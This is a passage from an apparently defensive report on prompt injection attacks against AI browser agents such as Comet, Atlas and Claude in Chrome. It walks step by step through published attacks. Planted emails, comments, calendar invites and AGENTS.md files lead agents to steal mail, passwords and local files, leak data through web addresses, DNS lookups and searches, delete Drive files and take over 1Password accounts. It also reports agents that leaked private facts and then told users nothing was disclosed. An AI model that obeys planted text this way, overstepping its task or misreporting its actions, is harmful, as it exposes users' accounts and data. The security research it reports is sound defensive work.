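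Sometimes the agent needs the session from the start. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) reports on PleaseFix, a group of attacks that the security firm Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. When the user asks the agent to sort the inbox, an instruction hidden in one email can lead it to read files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts. The email takes the place of the supplier's page, but the agent can't read it without access to the mailbox. The reviewer can still deny the agent access to the storage session and require approval for changes.

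### Why the agent carries on

A person who set out to summarise a web page would probably notice if they ended up emptying a storage bin. The agent has only its context to go by. By L3, that context includes the planted text, which can give a plausible reason for opening the mail. By L4, it also includes the agent's own decision to open the mail, so the next step can look like part of an existing plan.

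Attackers write their text to encourage this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. It gives the example of an email, devised by outside researchers in 2025, that mixed instructions to steal an employee's name and address with ordinary office chores, such as finishing job descriptions and checking a budget. The email also claimed that the assistant already had authorisation.

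The attack worked 50 percent of the time in a test where the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source about a new employee process. The planted chores fitted this request very well, so the figure is weak evidence about narrower tasks. Stuckey advised users to prefer narrow requests for much the same reason. Asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to review all emails and take whatever actions they need. The request in the supplier example is fairly narrow, so reading the user's mail would probably be harder to justify as part of the task.

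No single step in a chain has to look harmful. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, defines a compositional attack as one that spreads a harmful effect over several operations, such as reading a file, changing a configuration and forwarding a message. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that partial steps can look benign on their own, which makes detection harder. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for agents, relies on individual tool calls looking benign in the same way. The steps in the example include opening mail and loading a web address, which users do all day. A filter that examined L4 alone would find only a request to a website. To recognise the leak, it would also need a record that the prices came from the user's mail and that the instruction to send them came from a stranger's review.

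*AGATE* therefore argues for carrying information about sources and authorisation from one operation to the next. Its evidence includes 153 attack records, but these mix single-step attacks with longer ones, so they don't show how often attackers need a chain.

Data can move between sites even without an attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner provoked a frame transfer with planted text, and *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same transfer can happen when a user asks for a summary in a text box on the page. Wang and colleagues tested five AI browsers and six underlying models, and found unauthorised transfers between sites both with and without planted instructions. A reviewer who looks only for signs of an attack would miss the transfers that happen during ordinary tasks.

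An attack can work even when the injected action doesn't seem to fit the user's task. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas, and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one result. The agent was meant to draft an out-of-office reply, but it followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a later version of Atlas against such attacks, but it also reported that the automated attacker could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps.

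A reviewer therefore can't rely on the agent to stop because a step is odd or a chain is long. Steps that are harmful in almost any context are easier to block in software. Few people who ask for a summary of a supplier's page want their storage bin emptied, so a block at D5 would rarely get in their way. A block on loading web addresses at L4 would make the browser nearly useless, so a defence there has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

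## Chains that read private data and send it out

A browser loads a web page by sending a server a request that contains the page's address. An address can hold a lot of text. It has a path after the site name and often further values, such as the search terms sent to a search page. In the supplier example, the agent leaked prices by writing them into an address and opening it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the request only on its way to the server, and here the server belongs to the attacker. The page it returns can look ordinary.

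An agent that is allowed to open any address can send data anywhere, even if the vendor gave it no command for sending. For this reason, Trail of Bits counts every tool that can make a web request as CTX_OUT. It also counts tools that only click or type in a page, since these can cause requests indirectly. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that data stays inside the browser just because the agent has no permission to email or upload.

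### Exit routes and who can observe them

The table lists five routes that researchers have used or described.

| Exit route | What the agent does | Who can observe the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Opens an address that contains the data | The owner of the server at that address |
| Submitted form | Types the data into a form on a page | The site that receives the form |
| Comment or message | Posts the data on a site where the user has an account | Anyone who can read the post, or the recipient of the message |
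| Name lookup | Opens an address with the data in the host name | Anyone who can read the lookup on its way, and the operators of the servers that answer it |
| Search query | Searches for the data together with unusual words | The search company, and the owner of a page that appears in the results |

The address route is the simplest, and Trail of Bits used it to leak a user's name. The attack on Atlas used the form route to send out the stolen frame content.

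Name lookups can also send data out, though less obviously. Before a browser contacts a server, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the server's numeric address, and the request contains the host name. Trail of Bits made an agent open an address whose host name included the data, under a well-known domain that the browser allowed. The site did not exist, so no page could load, but the lookup had already sent the data. An attacker can read it only if the lookup is unencrypted and they can watch the traffic, for instance on a shared wireless network. A host name is also limited to about 250 characters, which is enough for a password but not for a mailbox.

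For the search route, Trail of Bits had the agent run a Google search that combined the data with rarely searched words. The browser contacts only Google, but Google's Search Console shows site owners which searches bring up their pages, so an attacker whose page comes up can read the query there.

A list of approved sites may not block these two routes. It stops the agent from opening the attacker's own server, but the lookup can concern an approved domain, and most companies would approve a search engine. Comments and messages raise the same problem, because the data goes to a site the user trusts, where the attacker is also a user.

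An agent can also reveal private data to a website through the options it picks, without writing the data down. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AgentTell*. In one scenario, the agent reads on a trade union's site that the user is the union's minutes secretary. Later it registers the user for an event on another site, which offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. If the agent picks the union, the event site's access log records the choice. Agents that had read the user's affiliation picked the matching option in 90.3 percent of sessions.

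The user had told the agent not to tell any website about personal details or other accounts. Across 20 scenarios, six models and 9,760 sessions, agents that held a private fact still revealed it through their choices in 61.1 percent of sessions. Even when agents had noted in their memory that they must not share the fact, they revealed it in 56.7 percent of sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user at the end that it had disclosed nothing.

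An agent might pick the union option out of habit rather than because of the private fact, so Shahriar and colleagues varied the fact and compared the results with sessions in which the agent had not seen it. They wrote the pages themselves, and every page offered a neutral option that worked equally well, so the rate on real sites could be higher or lower. The choice also reveals only which of the site's options applies to the user, which is much less than the text of an email. But no attacker planted anything on these pages, so a defence that looks for planted instructions would not find any.

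### From a Reddit comment to a login code

The best-known theft from an AI browser used the comment route. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described an attack on Comet that Chaikin had found on 25 July 2025, sixteen days after the browser's launch. Both worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent of its own. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The user opens a Reddit post and presses Comet's button for summarising the page. One of the comments contains an attacker's instructions, hidden behind a spoiler tag.
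2. The agent reads the comment with the rest of the page and follows it. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
3. The agent enters this address on a Perplexity login page, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
4. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the password.
5. The agent replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password.
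6. The attacker reads the reply and can now log in to the user's Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after pressing the button. The attacker didn't need a server, because Reddit delivered both the instructions and the stolen data. A rule that let the agent send data only to the site it was summarising would not have stopped the attack.

During the attack, the agent caused Perplexity to create the password and then collected it from the mailbox. Many other services send login codes and reset links to the same mailbox, so access to it can amount to access to those accounts. A reviewer who judges the mailbox only by the messages already in it will therefore underestimate the risk.

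According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. They also asked whether a browser needs access to email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. As with the supplier's page, the chain would have stopped at Gmail if the browser had no logged-in mail session, and the attacker would not have got the password.

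It is less clear whether Perplexity fixed the flaw. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and put in a first fix, which Brave found to be incomplete the next day. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published a week later. It then tested again, concluded that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it a second time. All of these dates and findings come from Brave.

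The disagreement probably arose because Perplexity could block the exact sequence that Brave had shown, and so pass a test of it, while a different wording or a different route to the same mailbox might still work. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Chaikin reported that Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser were still open to prompt injection, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix. By then the vendors had added approval prompts and labels for untrusted content.

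### A link that carries the request

Comet could also receive an attacker's instructions without reading a hostile page. The browser-security company LayerX found that a link could start a conversation with Comet's assistant, because the browser treated part of the address as a question from the user. An attacker could write the question into a link and send it by email or place it on a website. Researchers called the attack CometJacking.

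When the user clicked, the assistant searched its memory and connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. It then encoded what it found and sent it to the attacker's server. Perplexity had a check meant to stop sensitive data from leaving, but the check did not detect the encoded data. In one test, LayerX collected the messages in a connected email account. In another, it collected calendar invitations, which showed who was meeting whom.

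The link put the attacker's words where the user's own request would go, whereas a Reddit comment reaches the model as page text. Training a model to give no authority to page text would therefore probably have helped little. The browser would have had to treat a question from a link as untrusted, or show it to the user before acting on it.

A connected service supplies data to the assistant directly, so the agent can read mail without opening a tab that the user might notice. A reviewer should therefore include every connected service in the list of accounts, even one that the user never opens in the browser.

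LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A month earlier, Perplexity had acknowledged Brave's report within two days, although both attacks gave a stranger private data from the user's email. LayerX claimed that a link could expose "any sensitive data" in the browser, but it tested only email and calendars, though the email leak alone is serious.

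### The audit before Comet's launch

Perplexity had known about this kind of theft since the spring. Trail of Bits carried out its audit in April 2025 and published an account of it in February 2026. The testers first mapped the system's two main zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles and cookies, and Perplexity's servers, with the chats and agent sessions. They then traced what data could move between the two through each of the assistant's tools, including those for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history.

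The map told them where to attack, and they built five working exploits. In each, the user asks for a summary of a page that the attacker controls, and emails from the user's Gmail account end up on the attacker's server. The pages used four kinds of deception, alone or together:

- directions that claimed to explain how to summarise the page
- fake security checks, such as a test for automated visitors
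- fake messages from the system that runs the assistant
- fake messages from the user

In three of the exploits described in detail, the agent opened an address that appeared to lead to another part of the attacker's site but redirected the browser to Gmail. The agent then copied the emails as if they were the missing part of the site and sent them out. In one case it put them in a web address, and in another it submitted them to a supposed safety checker, which replied that the content was safe. Controls have to check the address where the browser arrives, because checking only the address the agent requests would miss the redirect.

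The exploit with fake user messages used two web pages. The first contained a claim that the user had authorised the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site, and the second relied on that claim. The agent had no independent record of what the user had allowed, so it could not check the claim.

Some attacks succeeded or failed because of small details. In one exploit, a trivial change to the text led the agent to identify the message as fraudulent and ignore it, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

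Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit, addressed to companies that build AI products:

1. Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before release.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust.
3. Test systematically with planted instructions, including attacks in several steps.
4. Give the agent only the permissions its main function needs, and check what it can actually reach.
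5. Validate and monitor what the model receives, as with any other untrusted input.

A buyer can act on the fourth without the vendor's help by leaving accounts signed out and services unconnected. The second and fifth depend on the vendor, so a buyer can only ask for evidence.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Brave's attack in July began with the same request for a summary and reached the same mailbox. Brave said the attack worked because Comet didn't separate page content from the user's instructions, which is the problem the second recommendation was meant to prevent. Perplexity may well have closed the five exploits, but the weakness behind them remained when the browser reached the public.

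### Cases from the summer and autumn of 2026

These thefts continued despite another year of work by vendors. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 test by LayerX, all six AI browsers and extensions tested copied a user's login credentials and sent them to an attacker.

The most thorough email theft came from Zenity's PleaseFix attacks. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how it worked on Claude in Chrome. The victim receives an email with invisible instructions and asks Claude to summarise the latest messages. The instructions then trick Claude into running the attacker's code, which uses the open Gmail session to fetch the full text of the emails and send it to the attacker's server.

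Roesner and Kohlbrenner had warned of this danger when they singled out Claude's ability to run scripts. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that its attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. The code collects the emails itself, so most of them may never enter the model's context, and a filter that inspects only the context would miss them.

The same attack shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an account the attacker controlled. The agent only has to change the sharing permission, because the attacker can open the files later from another computer. Zenity also repeated an attack that Brave had shown on Comet, which steals login codes. The attacker started a sign-in or password reset at Slack or X, and Claude watched Gmail for the code and passed it to the attacker.

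Zenity reported these findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative" and had not fixed them when SecurityWeek published its article. OpenAI acknowledged a separate report about Atlas but had not fixed that issue either.

Copilot in Edge leaked the user's entire browsing history. Zenity first planted false entries in that history, which takes a single click by the user or the agent. The agent later read the entries as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone clears the history by hand, even if the user closes the hostile page or starts a new chat, so weeks could pass between the visit to that page and the leak.

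Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it gains from alarming results. But according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, some of the five vendors issued fixes, which suggests the attacks worked. Others said the browsers were working as intended. That can be true of each action separately, since a user may want the agent to read mail, open a page or share a file, but a chain of these actions can send the user's files to a stranger.

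Other attacks that summer came from a second extension in the same browser. Manifold Security found that any extension could make Claude in Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because Claude did not check whether the user had made the click that started one of its nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. The finding covers reading the data, and an attacker would still need one of the exit routes to send it out.

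In September, Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, demonstrated the full chain from reading private data to sending it out. Weizman's attack, BragJack, used one malicious extension to take over the AI features of five products, including Comet, Edge and Claude in Chrome. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that it could make an agent summarise a user's emails and send them out. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that some demonstrations also reached files and sensors.

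BragJack fed the agent a complete set of instructions, so the attacker didn't need to plant text in anything the user asked about. But the user must already have installed the malicious extension, which makes the attack harder to start than one that needs only an email. A company can also prevent it more easily, by controlling which extensions its staff can install.

The vendors treated it as an ordinary security flaw. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and other vendors paid rewards, according to Trent. Engineers can locate and repair a missing barrier between an extension and an agent, but they may find no faulty line of code when an agent follows instructions in an email. That may be why the industry files reports of such attacks under "informative" or "Not Applicable". These labels give a buyer little evidence about whether the attack still works.

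### Laboratory demonstrations and real victims

All the thefts described here were demonstrations by researchers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, for example, used their own accounts and test pages, with no sensitive data from real users. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

Criminals have nevertheless begun to target AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Those attempts were aimed at taking money, not data. In August, Zenity reported an active campaign that stole credentials. The attackers hid the attack in "skills", add-ons for AI agents, so it did not depend on an AI browser reading a hostile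 page.

The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring. In a successful theft, the user asks for a summary and may well receive one, while the data leaves in a request that looks like normal browsing. The mail provider sees a valid session on the user's own computer. Unless the browser records the addresses the agent opened, the user and any investigator may find little evidence of the theft.

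## Chains that delete files or change accounts

Some attackers want to make changes rather than just copy a user's data, such as deleting files, sending a message in the user's name or taking over an account. Once the planted text is in the agent's context, the agent only has to find the right page and press the right button.

When the agent clicks "Delete" in a cloud storage tab, the request comes from the owner's browser, in the owner's session and through the site's own page. It looks like any other file deletion, so the server has little basis for rejecting it. If the site shows an "Are you sure?" prompt, the agent can confirm it too.

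Some agents can change data without using the page, because a connected service can give them direct write access as well as read access. The service can identify the request as coming from a connected app, but it carries the request out because the user has authorised that app.

### The Google Drive deletion

The clearest case of deletion comes from Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. Rousseau (2025), in *From Inbox to Wipeout*, described how one email made Comet delete files from a user's Google Drive. The attack, which Straiker published on 4 December, went as follows:

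1. The user connects Comet to Gmail and Google Drive, so that it can read mail and move, rename or delete files.
2. The attacker sends an email that looks like a colleague's friendly note about tidying up. It lists three jobs: organise the Drive, delete loose files or files of certain types, and check the result.
3. The user asks Comet to check the email and complete all recent organisation tasks.
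4. Comet searches the inbox, finds the attacker's email and treats it as one of those tasks.
5. Comet moves the files to Drive's trash without asking the user to confirm.

Straiker calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim never clicks a malicious link, though they still have to make the request in the third step.

The Hacker News reported that the attack could wipe a user's entire Drive. The instructions in the demonstration email were narrower, and the files went to the trash, where the user could presumably have restored them. Rousseau also warned that such instructions could spread quickly across shared folders and team drives, but did not demonstrate this. It is plausible because an agent that can edit a team folder can remove files that colleagues depend on, even if those colleagues have never used an AI browser.

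Rousseau attributes the attack's success partly to the way the email was written. The sender politely set out the requests in order and asked the reader to take care of them on the sender's behalf. From the test runs, Rousseau concluded that agents are less likely to object to tasks presented this way, but gave no figures. The academic study that Rousseau cites measured how tone affects a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not whether agents object to tasks. The user's own request may explain more of the attack's success, because the user told Comet to carry out whatever tasks it found in the inbox.

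### Whether this was prompt injection

The Hacker News also wrote that the attack "neither relies on a jailbreak nor a prompt injection". That wording doesn't appear in Rousseau's post, and a caption there describes the user's request as "triggering the hidden prompt injection".

The caption is right to call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker planted instructions in an email and Comet followed them as if they were the user's own. An indirect prompt injection doesn't require hidden text, fake system messages or any other trick.

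Comet was arguably following the user's instruction to carry out tasks from the inbox, but the user presumably meant tasks from people entitled to set them. Comet deleted the files without establishing that the sender was one of those people. If the user's manager had sent the same email, the request would have been legitimate.

This makes the attack hard to detect with a filter that looks for suspicious phrases. Comparing each action with the user's request may not help much, because deleting clutter is part of organising. Rousseau recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation for mass deletion, emptying the trash and bulk renaming. This works no matter who wrote the email, as long as the user reads the confirmation request.

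### Deleted emails and an unwanted resignation

Anthropic and OpenAI both found similar failures in their own tests. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) gives more detail on the false security notice mentioned earlier. The email imitated a message from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the emails, explaining that the security team had requested it.

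Anthropic ran the test in an autonomous mode, in which Claude asks the user for confirmation less often. With the usual confirmations, a user might have stopped the deletion. But the attacker's email contained a false approval, and Claude accepted it in place of a real one.

Anthropic then changed Claude's standing instructions and began adding classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. When Claude read the same email again, it said the message appeared to be phishing and left the mailbox alone. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the defences together only roughly halved the success rate of Anthropic's test attacks.

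Anthropic has since added a classifier that compares what Claude is about to do with what the user originally asked for and blocks actions that don't match, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. But Anthropic warns in its permissions guide that nothing checks Claude's actions automatically if the user chooses "Skip all approvals".

The guide's ban on permanent deletion covers emptying the trash and "deleting emails, files, or messages", but it isn't clear whether moving a file to the trash counts. A reviewer can find out by asking Claude to delete a worthless file.

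OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which Atlas followed a planted instruction and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The missing reply would at least have given the user a sign that something was wrong.

OpenAI gave the retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase, and it advised users to review these requests carefully. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked before sending the resignation. Either the safeguard failed, or the agent did ask and the demonstration shows that a confirmation request does little to protect a user who approves it without reading.

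Checking the agent's actions against the user's request should work better here than in the Drive attack. Resigning has nothing to do with an out-of-office reply, whereas deleting loose files fits a request to complete organisation tasks. A narrow request also gives the check something definite to compare with, which is a second benefit of OpenAI's advice to avoid broad requests.

Atlas remained vulnerable to attacks of this kind after the retraining. In January 2026, Zenity reported two more to OpenAI, and SecurityWeek found them still unpatched in August, days before Atlas shut down. Both began with a comment planted on the social network X. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, and the agent went to WhatsApp, where it read the contact list and sent phishing messages to every contact.

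In the other, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had stopped the agent from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent prompted Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to place the order. To prevent purchases, a reviewer therefore has to consider every way a site lets customers buy, which may include a chat window.

### Comet and the unlocked password manager

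An attacker gains much more by changing an account that protects other accounts. The password manager 1Password, for example, stores a user's logins in an encrypted vault. To open the vault on a new device, a user needs both the account password and a code called the Secret Key, so an outsider can't get in with only a stolen password. 1Password cannot recover the Secret Key if the user loses it.

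The agent can use access the user already has. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet with the 1Password extension installed, an integration that Perplexity and 1Password announced in September 2025. While the extension was unlocked, the browser could sign in to the vault's website automatically. In Zenity Labs' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.

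The attacker sends a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions further down. When the user asks Comet to handle the meeting, it opens the vault in the background. In the simpler version of the attack, Comet looks up one saved login, reveals the password and sends it out in a web address. The second version takes over the whole account:

1. Comet opens the account settings and starts a password change.
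2. The extension fills in the current password.
3. Comet sets a new password that the attacker has chosen.
4. 1Password offers a recovery document, and Comet takes the account's email address and Secret Key from it.
5. Comet sends these to the attacker, then gives the user a harmless reply.

Many sites ask for the current password before a change, an old precaution meant to stop someone who finds an unlocked computer from taking over the account. The second step defeats this precaution because the extension had the password and supplied it.

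Two-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, would have kept the attacker out even with the new password and the Secret Key. It wouldn't have undone the password change, so the user might still have lost access. Single sign-on, in which an employer's system controls the login, would have prevented the password change unless an administrator approved it. Neither would have protected the saved logins in the simpler version, because the vault was already open.

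#### Who fixed what

Zenity Labs reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) explains the company's position and lists several limits on the extension. The extension fills in a login only on a matching site, gives access to one item at a time, and does nothing while locked.

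These limits are real, but they don't cover the route Zenity Labs used. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an agent may be able to sign in to the vault's website, where it can edit items and change settings as the user could. An attacker who takes over the account also doesn't need to export the vault one item at a time.

1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in. Users can also make the extension ask, in a pop-up that the agent can't see, before it fills in a login. According to Zenity Labs, the two settings together would have made the attack impossible. But when Zenity Labs published its findings, automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults.

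Perplexity introduced its own measures on 13 February 2026. It improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent from particular sites. Zenity Labs considers site blocking the strongest measure because it works regardless of how planted instructions affect the model. Blocking 1Password would have prevented the whole attack, but users have to add each site by hand.

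Zenity (2026) announced in March that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before publication. Zenity Labs' technical account is a better guide because it is more cautious. In it, Zenity Labs warns that attackers will find ways around the new detection. It also warns that the strongest protections work only for people who switch them on, so anyone who uses Comet with a password manager should check the settings of both.

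### Logins and history entries the user didn't create

An attacker can also do harm without entering the user's account, by silently signing the browser in to the attacker's own account. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a "magic link", which signs in whoever opens it without asking for a password. When the user asked for a summary of the hostile page, the agent opened the link.

From then on, any document the user uploads to that site would reach the attacker without further action by the agent. Two-factor login on the user's account doesn't help, because the attacker never tries to log in to that account. The user's best chance of catching this is to notice the wrong name or an unfamiliar inbox.

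The history attack was possible because some AI browsers add every page the agent opens to the user's browsing history, or give the agent a tool for adding pages. Trail of Bits used this to fill a history with illegal sites. An employer or investigator who later read the history might well conclude that the user had visited them.

False entries can also affect what the agent does later. Zenity used the method behind the leak from Copilot in Edge on two other browsers. On Gemini in Chrome, the attack deleted live servers in the victim's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. On Atlas, the agent gave the attacker access to a private repository on GitHub, where developers store source code.

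Trail of Bits recommends running the agent in an isolated browser, where it cannot set the user's cookies or write to the user's history. This would stop both the silent login and the false history entries that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

### Which changes are hardest to undo

These changes differ in seriousness, and a reviewer who treats them alike will ask for too many approvals or too few. One way to rank them is by how much help the user needs to repair the damage and whether anyone has a reason to resist the repair. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to repair.

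| Change | What repair takes | What can prevent it | Demonstrated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the trash | The user restores it | Someone has emptied the trash | Google Drive files, Comet |
| Permanent deletion | A backup, or help from the provider | No copy exists | Live servers at AWS, Gemini in Chrome (if no backup existed) |
| Sent message | A prompt correction to every recipient | Recipients have already acted on it | Resignation letter and WhatsApp messages, Atlas |
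| Payment | A refund from the shop or the bank | The payee keeps the money or goods | Amazon order, Atlas |
| Changed recovery address | Proof to the provider of who owns the account | The attacker can pose as the owner | None among these attacks; the 1Password takeover is closest |

A recovery address is the email address where a service sends a reset link when someone can't log in. It comes last because the user needs it to repair other damage. An attacker who controls it can reset the password again after the user changes it, then delete files or send messages from the account.

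The middle of the order is debatable. A shop may refund a small card payment within days, but a user can't take back a trade secret once a recipient has read it. Permanent deletion is worst for a user who has no other copy. The amount also matters, since a thousand files missing from a team drive can stop work for a day even if they are all in the trash.

Vendors' rules only partly follow this order. Anthropic prohibits purchases and permanent deletion, but allows Claude to modify permission settings if the user explicitly agrees. Its guide doesn't specifically mention recovery addresses, so a company should ask which rule applies to changing them, or keep the agent away from account settings.

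The ranking also assumes that the user notices the change in time. Friends who receive phishing messages will probably complain within the hour. A file in the trash is easy to restore only until someone empties the trash or the service does so automatically. An extra name on a GitHub repository's access list may go unnoticed for months. The owner can remove it in seconds, but the attacker keeps any code already copied.

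## Chains that reach the user's computer: local files, downloads and other programs

The attacks described so far took or changed things in online accounts. A user's computer also holds files that were never put online, such as tax returns and lists of passwords, and runs programs that can do far more than a web page can. Browser makers have spent years restricting web pages' access to these files and programs, but an AI browser's agent can get around those restrictions by following a page's instructions.

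### The sandbox and four openings

A browser divides its work among processes, parts of the program that run separately and have their own memory. The main process handles files and network connections, while renderer processes draw pages and run their scripts. Each renderer runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that stops it from opening files or starting programs directly. If a page needs something from the disk, its renderer has to send a request to the main process, which can reject it.

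Chrome also runs each website in its own renderer process, a design called site isolation. A hostile page that exploits a bug to take over its renderer still can't read the bank's page, which is in another process. To get further, the attacker normally needs a second bug that breaks the sandbox. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al.) describes such an escape as notoriously difficult in modern browsers.

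These barriers confine web pages, but the agent works outside them on the user's behalf. Depending on the product and its settings, it may have up to four openings to the computer:

- Local addresses begin with file:// and point to a folder or file on the computer instead of a website. The browser displays the contents when the user opens one.
- Downloads and uploads move files between websites and the disk.
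- Extensions run in the same browser as the agent, and a malicious one may be able to give the agent commands.
- Channels to other programs let the browser exchange messages with software on the computer, such as a coding agent that can run commands.

### From a calendar invitation to a password file

Zenity Labs used a local address to steal a file through Comet. It first asked Comet directly to open a local folder, and Comet did so, as an ordinary browser would. An attacker therefore didn't have to give the agent a new ability, only a reason to use one it already had. Zenity Labs set up one Google account for the attacker and another for the victim, and the attack went as follows:

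1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation to a job interview. It has ordinary details at the top and, far below them, directions to an outside web page.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet reads the whole invitation and opens the attacker's page in the background, as if this were part of accepting.
4. A button on that page leads to a local address, and Comet starts looking through the computer's folders.
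5. Comet finds a file of passwords, which Zenity Labs had made up for the test, and reads it.
6. Comet puts the contents into a web address on the attacker's site and loads it.

In one run, Comet warned the user only after the data had been sent. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning. A user who is warned late can still change their passwords, but can't undo the theft of a file.

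In this attack, the user asked Comet only to accept a meeting, and Comet still searched the disk. The request was narrower than in the Google Drive deletion, where the user had made the attacker's job easier by telling Comet to complete whatever tasks it found in the inbox. Narrow requests probably help, but this case is a good reason not to rely on them.

Zenity Labs also explains that anyone can install the browser, so an attacker can open a test account and rewrite the invitation until it works reliably with many different requests before sending it to the victim. Zenity Labs gives no success rate for its own invitation. It adds that this testing creates unusual activity, which the vendor might notice.

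#### The repair

Zenity Labs reported the attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December, classified it as critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the agent could still browse local folders through a slightly different form of address. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked, almost four months after the report. Zenity announced its Comet findings in March.

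The fix is in the browser's code, which now blocks the agent from opening or working in a file:// address, whatever its instructions are. Users can still open local files themselves. Zenity Labs considers Comet's stricter confirmation rules a softer barrier because they rely more on the model.

The first fix missed one form of address, which shows that a block in code can be incomplete too. But engineers could identify the missing form, add it and test the result. Brave's dispute with Perplexity over the Reddit attack did not end as conclusively, because an attacker could always try another wording.

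Perplexity's block closes only the first of the four openings, and only in Comet. OpenAI mentions only uploads when it explains its extension's "Allow access to file URLs" setting, but the setting's name suggests broader access. A reviewer who turns it on should test, with a worthless file, whether the agent can also open a local folder.

### How a download can link two agents

A downloaded program normally can't run until the user approves it. Operating systems don't apply that check to plain text files, because opening one was harmless before coding agents existed. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run code on the user's computer. When one starts in a folder, it looks there for a file of instructions, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers write these files to explain how a project works, and the agent follows them.

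If a hostile page saves a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, and the user later starts a coding agent there to sort some files, the page's author has given instructions to an agent that can run programs. The browser agent may have only visited the page.

In Trail of Bits' terms, the download is REV_CTX_IN for the browser because it changes something on the user's side. It becomes INJECTION when the coding agent reads the file. A reviewer who approves the two agents separately could easily miss this connection, and a record of the browser's actions would end at the download.

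#### What happened on a customer's machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a real case in which a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file was aimed at Codex and written to look like ordinary engineering notes. The company's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran.

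Nobody knew how the file had got there. The case shows that someone wrote such a file and that an agent began to follow it, but not that a website delivered it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) makes the same distinction. It also traces the package to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS tool, so it is unclear how much harm the installation would have done.

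#### What Forever Security reproduced

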